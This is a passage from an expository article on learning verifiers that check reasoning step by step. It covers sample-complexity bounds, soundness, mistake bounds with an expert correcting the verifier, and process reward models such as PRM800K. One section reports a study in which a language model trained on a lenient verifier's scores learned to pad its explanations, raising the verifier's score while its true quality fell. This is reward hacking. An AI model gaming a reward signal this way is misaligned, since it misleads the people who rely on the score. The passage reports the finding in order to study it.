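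These 60 beginnings cover about 1.1 trillion wrong sequences of 20 moves. Every wrong sequence departs from the listed solution at some move, and its beginning through that move is one of the 60. A verifier that rejects all 60 therefore rejects every wrong sequence at its first wrong move. If the list has several solutions, the learner merges their shared beginnings into a tree and does the same at each branching point.

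The same proof of the bound then works with problems in place of solutions. If a candidate accepts a wrong solution to a problem or rejects a listed one, it misclassifies at least one of the examples built from that problem. With a million candidates, 337 problems are enough for the learner to be 95% confident that, on at least 95% of new problems, its verifier accepts the listed solutions and no others.

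This procedure doesn't need an expert to mark errors, but someone has to guarantee that the list of correct solutions is complete. All 60 negative labels depend on there being no correct solution outside the list. If the list omits one, the learner marks the first step that departs from the list as wrong. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't recognise legitimate solutions that its source would not produce. A teacher makes the same mistake when marking from an answer key that gives only one method. Assuming a complete list is reasonable for a program that always searches in the same order, but most mathematical proofs can be written in many ways.

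Ordinary language causes a second difficulty, which is the amount of computation required. If a step can be any of the 10^80 sequences of 20 words counted earlier, almost all steps are departures. The learner still needs only 337 problems, because the bound for a finite class doesn't depend on the number of possible steps. But testing a candidate on 10^80 departures one at a time would take too much computation, so the learner would need a shortcut.

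A verifier this strict can also solve problems. In the sliding-tile puzzle, one can try the four possible first moves, keep the one the verifier accepts, and repeat this for each later move. This finds the whole solution in at most 80 checks. Learning such a verifier is therefore about as hard as learning a generator when problems have a single solution and few possible steps.

The equivalence does not hold if the verifier only has to judge finished solutions. Some logic puzzles have exactly one way of setting *n* variables to true or false that satisfies the rules. Checking a complete setting against the rules is fast, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can find the right setting for every such puzzle.

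### Soundness from one correct solution per problem

When a problem has too many correct solutions to list, the learner may get just one, chosen at random. It never sees a wrong solution, and it can't construct one because a departure from the solution it saw may be the start of another correct one.

For most problems, the verifier must still reject every wrong solution. A verifier that rejected everything would meet this requirement, so Balcan and colleagues also require the verifier to accept a given share of the correct solutions, such as half. They prove that learning some classes then takes a number of examples proportional to |*H*| instead of its logarithm.

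An example with a single problem shows why. Its possible solutions fall into a million blocks of equal size. All the solutions in one block are wrong, and all the others are correct. There are a million candidate verifiers, each rejecting exactly one block. This resembles the one-hole class, except that there is always a hole and it is a block instead of a single item.

Suppose the learner has seen 250,000 correct solutions. They come from at most 250,000 blocks, so the learner knows nothing about at least 750,000 others. Each of these is equally likely to be the wrong one.

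To accept half of the correct solutions, the verifier must accept something from at least 500,000 blocks. The learner has seen at most 250,000 of them, so at least 250,000 are guesses. If exactly 750,000 blocks are unseen, the probability that the wrong one is among the guesses is at least one in three. If the learner has seen fewer blocks, it has to guess more, and the risk is higher. After 337 examples, the risk is almost 50%.

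The learner here may return any verifier. If it had to return one of the million candidates, it would do much worse, because only the true one is sound. After 500,000 correct solutions, at least half the candidates would still fit those examples, so the chance of picking the right one would be at most two in a million.

A single wrong solution, labelled as wrong, would be enough to identify the block from among a million candidates. Natarajan (1989) remarks in *On Learning Sets and Functions* that one well-chosen example is enough to decide between two candidates.

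The example has to be well chosen. If an expert labels solutions drawn evenly from all the blocks, each has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from the wrong block, so the expert would have to label about three million for a 95% chance of finding an error. If the expert already knows where the error is, labelling one solution is enough. A language model that often makes this mistake could also help. If 1% of its solutions fall in the wrong block, labelling 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding an error.

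Correct solutions alone are eventually enough for any finite class. The learner can use the cautious rule from the first section, accepting only what every consistent candidate accepts. This is sound but may reject too many correct solutions at first. The same argument as before bounds how long that lasts. The cautious rule accepts whatever some set of candidates all accept, and a million candidates form 2^1,000,000 sets. The formula therefore applies with 2^|*H*| in place of |*H*|, and the logarithm becomes |*H*| ln 2, or about 693,000.

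The other factor changes as well. If the verifier rejected more than half of the correct solutions on more than 5% of problems, it would reject more than 2.5% of correct solutions overall. With ε set to 0.025, about 28 million correct solutions are enough for any class of a million candidates. On the blocks, the cautious learner needs only about 700,000, since by then it has usually seen half of them.

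### What the numbers compare

The table shows what each goal requires for a million candidates and 95% confidence.

| | Accuracy | Soundness, all correct solutions | Soundness, one correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | random solutions, correct and faulty | random problems, each with every correct solution | random problems, each with one random correct solution |
| Source of negative examples | an expert marks the first faulty step | the learner constructs them from the list | none |
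| Guarantee | right on 95% of solutions from the same source | on 95% of problems, accepts the correct solutions and nothing else | on 95% of problems, accepts nothing wrong and at least half of what is correct |
| Examples needed | 337 solutions | 337 problems | over 250,000 solutions for some classes |

The difference between 337 and 250,000 in the first and last columns reflects different guarantees as well as the lack of negative examples, and the blocks show how much the guarantees matter. If all blocks are equally common in the test, the learner can reach 95% accuracy with no examples, because any candidate it picks will be wrong about at most two blocks in a million. That candidate is still almost certainly unsound. If instead a block the candidate gets wrong makes up more than 5% of the solutions, 337 marked solutions will almost certainly include one from that block.

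The two columns on soundness make a better comparison, because both require the verifier to reject every wrong solution to most problems. The learner with complete lists also accepts all the correct solutions. No expert marks errors in either case, but a learner with a complete list knows that any solution not on the list is wrong.

Even this comparison isn't exact, because 337 is the number of problems, and the list of correct solutions for each one can be long. With one solution per block, the complete list for the block problem would contain 999,999 solutions. A learner would need only that one problem, but collecting its solutions would be more work than collecting 250,000 at random. When each problem has exactly one correct solution, the two kinds of data are the same, and 337 problems with one solution each are enough for a learner that knows this.

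The earlier result shows that, for the worst class, a learner that sees only random correct solutions needs a number of examples linear in the size of the class to produce a perfectly sound verifier. This lower bound doesn't apply to learners with complete lists, and some classes are much easier even without them. The 2026 paper by Balcan and colleagues summarises the result too broadly, leaving out these limits.

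### Classes for which correct solutions are enough

Suppose every step of a proof applies one of 20 axioms, only some of which are valid. Each candidate verifier has its own set of axioms and accepts a proof if every step uses an axiom in that set. There are 2^20 candidates, or just over a million, so this class is about as large as the one with the blocks.

The learner can accept exactly those axioms that have appeared in a correct proof. The resulting verifier is sound, because every axiom in a correct proof is valid. It also soon accepts most correct proofs, because any axiom missing from the sample is probably one that few proofs use. By the formula with ε = 0.025, 675 correct proofs are enough for the guarantee in the last column of the table, whereas 250,000 were too few for the blocks.

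The difference is whether combining two candidates gives another candidate. If one verifier accepts axioms 1, 2 and 3 and another accepts 2, 3 and 4, both accept only the proofs that use no axioms other than 2 and 3. A third candidate accepts exactly those proofs. A class is *intersection-closed* if this is true of any two candidates. The cautious rule is then always one of the candidates, so the learner chooses among |*H*| rules instead of 2^|*H*|, and the logarithm is small again. The blocks don't have this property, because two candidates together reject two blocks and no single candidate does.

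The VC dimension ranks the two classes in the opposite order. It is 1 for the blocks, because no candidate rejects solutions from two different blocks, and 20 for the axioms, because the candidates can label 20 proofs in any combination if each proof uses a different axiom. Twenty is the largest value possible for a class of this size. Natarajan describes a class with the same structure, in which a rule requires some subset of *n* conditions to hold, and notes that the class has 2^*n* rules. For the axioms, the conditions would be "does not use axiom 1", "does not use axiom 2" and so on.

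The classical result on positive examples implies that learning from correct examples alone depends on the VC dimension of all intersections of the verifiers. Intersections of the block verifiers can reject any combination of blocks, so their VC dimension is a million. Intersecting the axiom verifiers produces no new verifiers, so the dimension stays at 20.

For an intersection-closed class, the cautious rule is called the *closure algorithm*. Balcan and colleagues trace it to work by B. K. Natarajan in 1987 and by David Helmbold, Robert Sloan and Manfred Warmuth in 1990. It also works for some infinite classes. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a medium build for a man. The true rule is a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet, which forms a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner draws the smallest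 upright rectangle around the men labeled as having a medium build and ignores the others.

This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it never includes anyone it shouldn't, but it can miss a strip along one or more of the four sides. Suppose a strip along one side contains a share ε/4 of all men. The probability that *m* random men include nobody from it is (1 − ε/4)^*m*. Adding this probability over the four sides shows that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) men are enough, or 351 for 5% error and 95% confidence. These 351 are a sample of all men, but the learner uses only the positive examples among them.

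Steve Hanneke's *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that, for every intersection-closed class, the closure algorithm achieves the best possible error bound up to a constant factor. This settled a question that Peter Auer and Ronald Ortner had left open. The comparison includes learners that use negative examples, so ignoring them, as the closure algorithm does, increases the worst-case error bound on these classes by at most a constant factor.

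Puzzles with hidden rules also fit the pattern. In one, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river without leaving certain pairs alone together. The farmer and the three items can each be on either bank, which makes 16 arrangements and 120 pairs of arrangements that a move might connect. Each possible verifier accepts some subset of those pairs, so there are 2^120 candidates. The learner accepts only moves that appear in the correct solutions it is given. It needs no examples of forbidden moves, and the bound is still only about 3,450 solutions.

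Being intersection-closed isn't enough without a finite VC dimension. Convex polygons with any number of sides are closed under intersection if the empty set and other degenerate cases count as polygons. But for any finite set of points on a circle, a polygon can contain any subset and exclude the rest, so the labels of new points there remain uncertain, as they did with half-planes.

### When the learner must return a candidate

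If the class isn't intersection-closed, the cautious rule may not be one of the candidates. A learner that has to return a candidate can sometimes still be accurate by choosing at random. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and each accepts the same standard solutions plus one unusual solution of its own. If the learner sees only standard solutions and then picks a candidate at random, the chosen verifier has at most a 1% chance of accepting any particular wrong solution.

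Ben-David and colleagues turn this idea into a general condition in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. Every sample must have a list of consistent candidates such that only a small share of them accept any given item that the cautious rule would reject. The length of the list may depend on how small the share has to be, but not on the sample. This condition and a finite VC dimension are together necessary and sufficient for a learner to be accurate from positive examples when it must return a candidate and may choose at random. The result refutes Natarajan's 1987 conjecture that his condition for learners that never accept a wrong item would also hold for learners that may accept a few.

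Choosing at random makes the verifier accurate but not sound. In the example, it will almost always accept one wrong solution, and a generator that tries enough variations may find it.

In their later paper, Ben-David and colleagues describe a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that a learner exists that makes no random choices. The class needs a set of items at least as large as every infinity in an infinite sequence of ever larger ones. Only countably many proofs can be written in words, so this result is no obstacle to checking them.

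### One wrong proof among the correct ones

The closure algorithm needs no negative examples, but it depends heavily on the positive ones being correct. If a single proof in the training set uses an invalid axiom, the learner adds that axiom to its set and never removes it. From then on, it accepts every wrong proof whose only fault is that axiom. Additional correct proofs don't help, because they can only add axioms.

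If a wrong proof is among the positive examples, the general cautious rule eliminates the true verifier, the one candidate that guarantees soundness. The guarantee also fails if the true verifier was never in the class. Balcan and colleagues prove versions of their results that don't require a perfect candidate. They do this for accuracy and for soundness with complete lists, but not for soundness from one correct solution per problem.

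An expert is therefore still necessary even when correct proofs are enough. The expert has to check that the proofs the learner treats as correct contain no errors, but doesn't have to find or explain errors in wrong proofs.

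## Learning to check reasoning while an expert corrects the verifier

The guarantees for a fixed set of examples no longer hold once a generator rewrites the steps that the verifier rejects, because the generator's solutions then drift away from the training data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the same drift in systems that train a generator on a learned verifier's scores.

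In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues let problems and solutions arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. In each round, the verifier either accepts a solution or marks a step as the first wrong one. An expert then identifies the true first wrong step or says there is none. The hypothesis class *H* must still contain a verifier that judges every step correctly.

Suppose the fifth step of a solution is the first wrong one. If the verifier names the seventh step, or accepts the whole solution, it has accepted a wrong step, which is a *soundness mistake*. If it names the third step, it has rejected a correct one, which is a *completeness mistake*. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes over a sequence of any length. This is a stronger requirement than learning in the limit because that total has a known bound, although the learner still can't tell which mistake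 was its last.

### Majority vote

A simple verifier keeps every candidate that agrees with the expert's corrections so far. It accepts a step if more than half of these candidates accept it, and stops at the first step it rejects.

If the majority vote wrongly accepts a step, more than half of the surviving candidates accepted it, and the correction eliminates them. If the vote wrongly rejects a step, at least half of the survivors rejected it, and the correction eliminates those. The true verifier always survives, so after *M* mistakes at least one candidate and at most |*H*|/2^*M* remain. *M* is therefore at most log₂ |*H*|, which allows at most 19 mistakes for a million candidates and 29 for a billion.

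### The price of never accepting an error

All 19 of those mistakes could be soundness mistakes, in which the verifier accepts a wrong step. To rule out soundness mistakes, the verifier has to reject every step that at least one remaining candidate rejects. Each wrong rejection still eliminates at least one candidate, but possibly only one, so the bound rises to |*H*| − 1.

The one-hole class with 999,999 items has a million candidates and reaches this bound. The cautious verifier rejects each item the first time it sees it. If all the items are correct, the expert has to correct the verifier 999,999 times.

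On the same class, a verifier that accepts everything until the expert marks an item as wrong makes at most one mistake. That correction is a negative example and eliminates every candidate but one, whereas correcting a mistaken rejection eliminates only one candidate.

The expert in this model also labels what the verifier rejects, so the cautious verifier would get the same negative example if the wrong item came up. Until then, it has to reject correct items. If the expert checked only accepted steps, negative examples could come only from accepted errors. Balcan and colleagues mention earlier work on such one-sided feedback, known as *apple tasting*.

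### A budget for accepted errors

Between these extremes, one can allow the verifier *k* soundness mistakes and ask how few mistakes of both kinds it can then guarantee.

Suppose a verifier must check an assistant's purchases against a spending limit without knowing the limit. The limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to a million, so there are a million possible limits. With *k* = 0, the verifier can approve only amounts up to the largest one the expert has already allowed. If the limit is a million and the purchases cost $2, $3, $4 and so on up to the limit, the verifier wrongly rejects all 999,999 of them.

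With *k* = 1, the verifier can also approve amounts up to $1,413 above the largest one known to be allowed. If one of those turns out to exceed the limit, at most 1,413 possible values for the limit remain. The verifier then becomes fully cautious and makes at most 1,412 more mistakes.

If it instead wrongly rejects a larger amount, the largest allowed amount rises by at least $1,414, and the verifier reduces its margin by a dollar, as it does after each wrong rejection. The minimum rises of $1,414, $1,413 and so on down to $2 add up to more than $1 million, so the verifier makes at most 1,413 mistakes in total.

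Balcan and colleagues use a *mistake tree* to find the best possible bound for any class. Each branching point is a partial solution whose last step the verifier must judge. One branch covers the case where the verifier accepts the step and the expert says it was wrong, and the other covers the case where the verifier rejects the step and the expert says it was correct, so every branch represents a mistake. For each path through the tree, some candidate must agree with all the expert's answers along it.

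An adversary can follow such a tree and contradict the verifier at every point. If every path with at most *k* soundness mistakes has at least *m* branches, a verifier that makes no random choices can't guarantee fewer than *m* mistakes while staying within its budget of *k* soundness mistakes. The paper proves that a verifier can achieve the largest such *m*. At each step, this verifier works out how many mistakes could follow if it wrongly accepts, which leaves *k* − 1 soundness mistakes, and if it wrongly rejects, which leaves *k*. It then gives the answer that could be followed by fewer mistakes.

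A tree with this property needs a separate candidate for each of its ends. There is at least one end for every way of placing up to *k* + 1 wrong acceptances among *m* mistakes, so *m* can be no larger than

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ |*H*|

allows, where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *m*. The table gives the resulting worst case for a million candidates.

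| Soundness mistakes allowed (*k*) | Total mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 | 19 |

The total reaches 19 at *k* = 13. Spending limits are as hard as any class of this size for every *k*, because choosing suitable amounts can turn any tree with up to a million ends into a mistake tree.

The budget matters more for some other classes and not at all for others. If the candidates differ in which of 20 axioms they accept, a verifier that accepts only axioms the expert has already allowed makes at most 20 mistakes, all of them wrong rejections. Accepting errors would not help, because no learner can guarantee fewer than 20 mistakes. The budget is essential for a class where a correct step must be a combination of some known vectors and one unknown vector in *d* dimensions. No finite number of mistakes is enough if the budget is below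 *d* − 1, but *d* − 1 mistakes are enough once it reaches that level.

Balcan and colleagues write that on an intersection-closed class, a soundness mistake is never worth risking if it is at least as bad as a completeness mistake. This is true of the axioms but not of every intersection-closed class. Spending limits are also intersection-closed, since two limits together allow whatever the lower one allows, yet a single soundness mistake there can prevent almost a million completeness mistakes. The cautious rule would do well on both classes if the purchases were random, but here they can arrive in the worst order.

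### Improving a weak generator

Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of getting each step right and a solution takes 20 steps. If we check only finished solutions, the generator will need about a million attempts, on average, to produce a correct one.

Suppose instead that a perfect verifier checks each step before the generator continues. If the generator gets ten tries at a step, all ten fail with probability 1/1,024. Over 20 steps, the chance of getting stuck is about 2%, and the generator needs only two tries per step on average.

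The calculation assumes that the generator is what the paper calls *α-good* on the problem, meaning that after any correct partial solution it has produced, its next step is correct with probability at least α. A step that is valid but can't lead to a solution would break this condition, so the expert has to reject such steps too. Several generators can also be used together, as long as at each step at least one of them produces a correct next step with probability at least α. For example, one might be good at calculus and another at proofs by induction.

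A learned verifier makes mistakes, so the system trains it on the steps that the generator and the verifier produce together. The expert labels these steps, and the verifier changes whenever it makes a mistake. This produces a limited number of versions, which the system tests on fresh problems, keeping one with few errors of each kind.

The theorem assumes that the problems come from a fixed source, that *H* contains a perfect verifier, and that the generators are α-good on a share γ of the problems. They may adapt to the verifier's answers, and they need to stay α-good only while those answers have all been right. Suppose the learning method makes at most *M*ₛ soundness mistakes and *M*꜀ completeness mistakes on any sequence. For a chosen ε and δ, the finished system then has these properties with probability at least 1 − δ:

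- It gives a wrong solution on at most a share εₛ = ε*M*ₛ/(*M*ₛ + *M*꜀) of problems.
- It answers "I don't know" on at most a share (1 − γ) + ε꜀ + εₛ + δ, where ε꜀ = ε*M*꜀/(*M*ₛ + *M*꜀).

For example, if *M*ₛ = 1, *M*꜀ = 99, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the system is wrong on at most 0.1% of problems and gives up on at most 15%. The proof uses about 8,000 training problems, plus a second set for choosing the version. If the verifier never makes soundness mistakes, the system never gives a wrong solution.

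The paper avoids the heavy requirements of soundness in the fixed-sample setting by requiring the verifier to reject only the wrong solutions that these generators actually propose when they work with it. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if someone swaps in a different generator or trains the old one further against the finished verifier.

The system also never returns to a step it has accepted, so one wrong acceptance can spoil everything that follows. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies a remedy for existing, imperfect verifiers. Its method occasionally erases part of what the generator has written, and the paper proves that this can keep the verifier's errors from growing during generation.

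Accepting errors may also do more harm when the verifier's scores are used to train the generator. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can compute exactly which reasons mattered. One of their flawed verifiers checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient but ignored irrelevant ones, and the model trained on its scores learned to pad its explanations. The verifier's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score raised that score to 0.87.

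In the main experiment, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, for the same amount of error in ranking explanations. Scoring too high also did more damage in replications, but the size of the difference remained uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an experiment on school mathematics, in which random wrong rejections did more harm than random wrong acceptances.

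### Why recorded corrections may not be enough

Balcan and colleagues prove that training a verifier on recordings of an expert judging a generator's steps can be much worse than having the expert correct the verifier as it works, even though the recordings contain both positive and negative examples. Training on recordings would be more convenient.

Their example has a small group of *n* steps, a fixed share of which (say a third) are wrong, and a huge group with exactly one wrong step. The generator usually proposes a random step from the huge group and occasionally one from the small group. But if the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the generator starts proposing the one wrong step from the huge group half the time.

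The expert never rejects a correct step, so the recordings don't show what happens afterwards. They almost certainly don't include the wrong step from the huge group, and they leave out much of the small group. A verifier trained on *m* recordings has only bad options for the steps it hasn't seen:

- If it rejects most of those in the huge group, it constantly rejects correct steps.
- If it accepts those in the small group, it accepts many errors directly.
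- If it rejects those in the small group but accepts those in the huge group, it sooner or later rejects a correct step. The generator then proposes the hidden wrong step, which the verifier accepts.

A verifier learned from recordings has either a completeness error of at least 3/64 or a soundness error at least proportional to *n*/*m*. A verifier that an expert corrects during *m* problems can reach a soundness error of about 1/*m*, apart from logarithmic factors, with a completeness error of about *n*/*m*. The proved constant for recordings is only about one thousandth when a third of the small group is wrong, so the theorem shows that the gap grows with *n* but establishes little about small classes.

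If each training problem has only a few correct solutions, the expert can list them all in advance, and a program can then answer the questions that come up in training. The program labels a partial solution correct exactly when one of the listed solutions begins that way. The verifier still learns from steps that it and the generator produce together, so it avoids the problem with recordings. This method requires a complete list, as in the 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues.

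### What the expert costs

In the example with 8,000 training problems, a generator that needs two tries for each of 20 steps would produce about 320,000 steps for the expert to label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard2Verify* that labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition problems took more than 500 hours of human work, including several rounds of review. At that rate, about 16 minutes per step, 320,000 labels would take about 86,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Simpler material would take less time to label, and a real system may need fewer than the 8,000 problems the proof requires.

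Language models are much cheaper labellers, but many accept too much incorrect reasoning. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 888 proofs that experts had judged. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 79% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73% of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues' own verifier uses a version of the cautious rule. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks.

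### When the expert is wrong

The theorems assume that the expert is never wrong, which is doubtful even for specialists. In *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether an answer contained incorrect logic. According to the paper, its regular graders probably do better, because they know their own questions best. *GTBench* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between some pairs of experts who graded graduate-level proofs in graph theory. *QEDBENCH* (2026) assigned two experts to each problem where possible and used a third to settle disagreements, which makes the labels more reliable but more expensive.

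Experts may also disagree about what counts as the first wrong step. Kong and colleagues note that the earliest error in a proof is often easy to repair, while a later one invalidates the argument. Their annotators therefore read the whole proof and mark fatal and recoverable errors separately. In Balcan and colleagues' model, an expert who reports the minor error does not report the fatal one after it.

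As with a fixed set of examples, a single wrong label can eliminate the true verifier. In the one-hole class, if the expert wrongly marks item 5 as incorrect, the learner concludes that 5 is the hole. From then on, it rejects 5 and accepts the real hole.

Majority vote tolerates expert errors better if a candidate that disagrees with the expert loses half its weight instead of being eliminated. Each time the weighted vote disagrees with the expert, the total weight falls by at least a quarter. If the expert mislabels *r* steps, the true verifier keeps a weight of at least 1/2^*r*. The vote therefore disagrees with the expert at most about 2.4(*r* + log₂ |*H*|) times, which is 72 for a million candidates and ten wrong labels. This bound covers both kinds of mistake together, and Balcan and colleagues leave open how to limit soundness mistakes separately when the expert is unreliable.

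They also leave open how to do the computation efficiently. A computer can easily take a vote among a million candidates, but not among the 2^120 possible verifiers for the river-crossing puzzle. The cautious rule provides a shortcut for that puzzle, but nobody has found one for most classes.

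## Two verifiers trained on expert marks: PRM800K and DeepSeekMath-V2

Developers of practical verifiers start with a language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and adjust it until its verdicts agree with experts' marks, rather than searching through a list of candidate rules. No theorem guarantees that the result is sound, so the evidence for this method comes from experiments. In 2023, OpenAI had people mark the individual steps of solutions. Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had mathematicians score whole proofs, and by the end of the project a program had taken over the scoring.

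### Marks on every step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human marks on the steps of solutions written by a language model. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. They used these marks to train a *process reward model*, a verifier that estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score of a whole solution is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of about 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.18.

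The cheaper alternative, an *outcome reward model*, learns from a single mark per solution. This mark usually records only whether the final answer is right, which a program can check.

Lightman and colleagues trained on PRM800K's step marks only up to the first wrong step, as in the theory of learned verifiers. They stopped there partly to make the comparison with outcome marks fair. Both kinds of mark give the same information about a correct solution, but for a wrong one, an outcome mark shows only that there is a mistake, while step marks also show where the first one is. This matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains a mistake and the model learns little from being told only that a solution is wrong.

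To test the verifiers, Lightman and colleagues took a set of new problems, generated 1,860 solutions to each, and had each verifier choose one solution per problem. The process model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

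These results don't isolate the effect of the step marks, because the two models learned from different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, but some of its "correct" marks went to faulty solutions that reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process model supplied the marks in place of experts, and small verifiers learned from identical solutions with different kinds of marks. Step marks gave the best results for every amount of data. Outcome marks from the large model also worked noticeably better than marks based only on the final answer, so faulty solutions marked "correct" explain part of the outcome model's weakness.

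All of these tests count only final answers. A verifier that picks a faulty solution with the right answer gets full credit, so the 78.2% does not measure whether the chosen solutions are sound.

### Choosing which mistakes to mark

Many wrong solutions contain obvious errors, and marking those is a poor use of an expert's time. Lightman and colleagues preferred to show their labellers *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current verifier rated highly although the final answer was wrong. If the answer key is right, the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, and the labeller's job is to find where. Lightman and colleagues retrained the verifier several times while collecting labels and used each new version to choose the next batch of solutions.

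These solutions are near misses selected for one particular learner. They resemble the counterexamples in Angluin's L*, which also show the learner where its current proposal fails.

Measuring the benefit with human labellers would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues again used the large model as the expert. A small verifier scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. For marking, they chose 80% from the most convincing solutions with wrong answers and the rest from the most convincing of those that remained. They estimate that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many marked solutions to achieve the same result.

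The estimate applies to a single round of selection. When the researchers retrained the small verifier between rounds, as they had done in the real collection, the process became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the final verifiers were no better.

### Replacing the step marks

The usual automatic substitute for a human's mark on a step is a *Monte Carlo* label. A language model completes the solution several times from that step, and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer. But this measures whether the model can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is correct.

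Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran eight completions per step and, in one version, labelled a step correct if at least one of them succeeded. If the model repairs a certain mistake in one out of five completions, the wrong step has an 83% chance of being labelled correct. On a problem so hard that only 5% of completions succeed even after a correct step, that step has a 66% chance of being labelled wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats the model's repair of its own mistakes as a major source of error in these labels and tries to correct for it.

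Zhang and colleagues compared several sources of labels on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any. The F1 score in the table below is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy at finding the first error in faulty solutions and its accuracy at passing correct ones. The last column gives the share of problems for which the verifier picked, from eight solutions, one with the right answer.

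| Source of the step labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo, their own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo, the older Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human marks were clearly the best for finding errors, with the fewest samples, but gave no advantage in picking right answers. None of the four verifiers did as well as taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the generator often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A strict verifier rejects such solutions and so loses points in the last column. Human step marks are therefore much more useful when the reasoning must be sound than when only the answer matters.

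Requiring two methods to agree improved the automatic labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the error at the same point. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the verifier trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

Language models have since become better labellers. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. To test the labels, they marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's votes. The majority vote matched their marks on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The verifier they trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, 11 points above the one trained on PRM800K, but its base model was also twice as large, so the gain can't be attributed to the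 labels alone.

Giving the labelling model the right answer also helped, but less than the voting did. A verifier trained on single checks scored 63.9, and one trained on checks made with access to the answer scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that a model that knows the answer tends to approve faulty steps in solutions that reach it and to reject sound steps in solutions that don't.

A verifier can also need far fewer human marks if they are used to filter its training examples. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, had a reasoning model write detailed checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks that agreed with the human marks on every step, and trained a verifier to write similar ones. This verifier used about 8,000 human marks and outperformed one trained from the same model on 712,000. The starting model could evidently already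 check mathematics to some extent, but its checks often ran too long or ended without a verdict, and the training mostly fixed that.

By then some general reasoning models did well on ProcessBench without training on any marks. According to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B found errors better than any of the specially trained process models in the comparison, including some more than twice its size.

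In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) removed all the marks from PRM800K. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and used the probabilities a language model gave these signs to judge where the first error was most likely to be. Judging many solutions together made this more reliable. A verifier trained this way picked the right answer out of eight for 60.1% of problems, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical verifier trained on the human marks.

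However, Zhang and colleagues' results show that human marks matter least when verifiers are tested on picking right answers. Gadetsky and colleagues accept that their verifier may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors. Their experiment also still used some of the experts' work, because Lightman and colleagues had chosen the solutions in PRM800K using an answer key and verifiers trained on human marks.

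Another option is to train only on whether the whole solution is right. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges every step and then the outcome, but its reward depends only on the outcome verdict. Its step judgements still improve, because accurate ones help it reach the right verdict.

### Scoring whole proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so neither Monte Carlo labels nor convincing wrong answers are available. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for such proofs, and then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier scores highly.

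Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, mainly from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising each one over several rounds because its first attempts were brief and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the mathematicians scored.

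The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis that lists any faults, and ends with a score. During training its reward, provided the output had the right format, was

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

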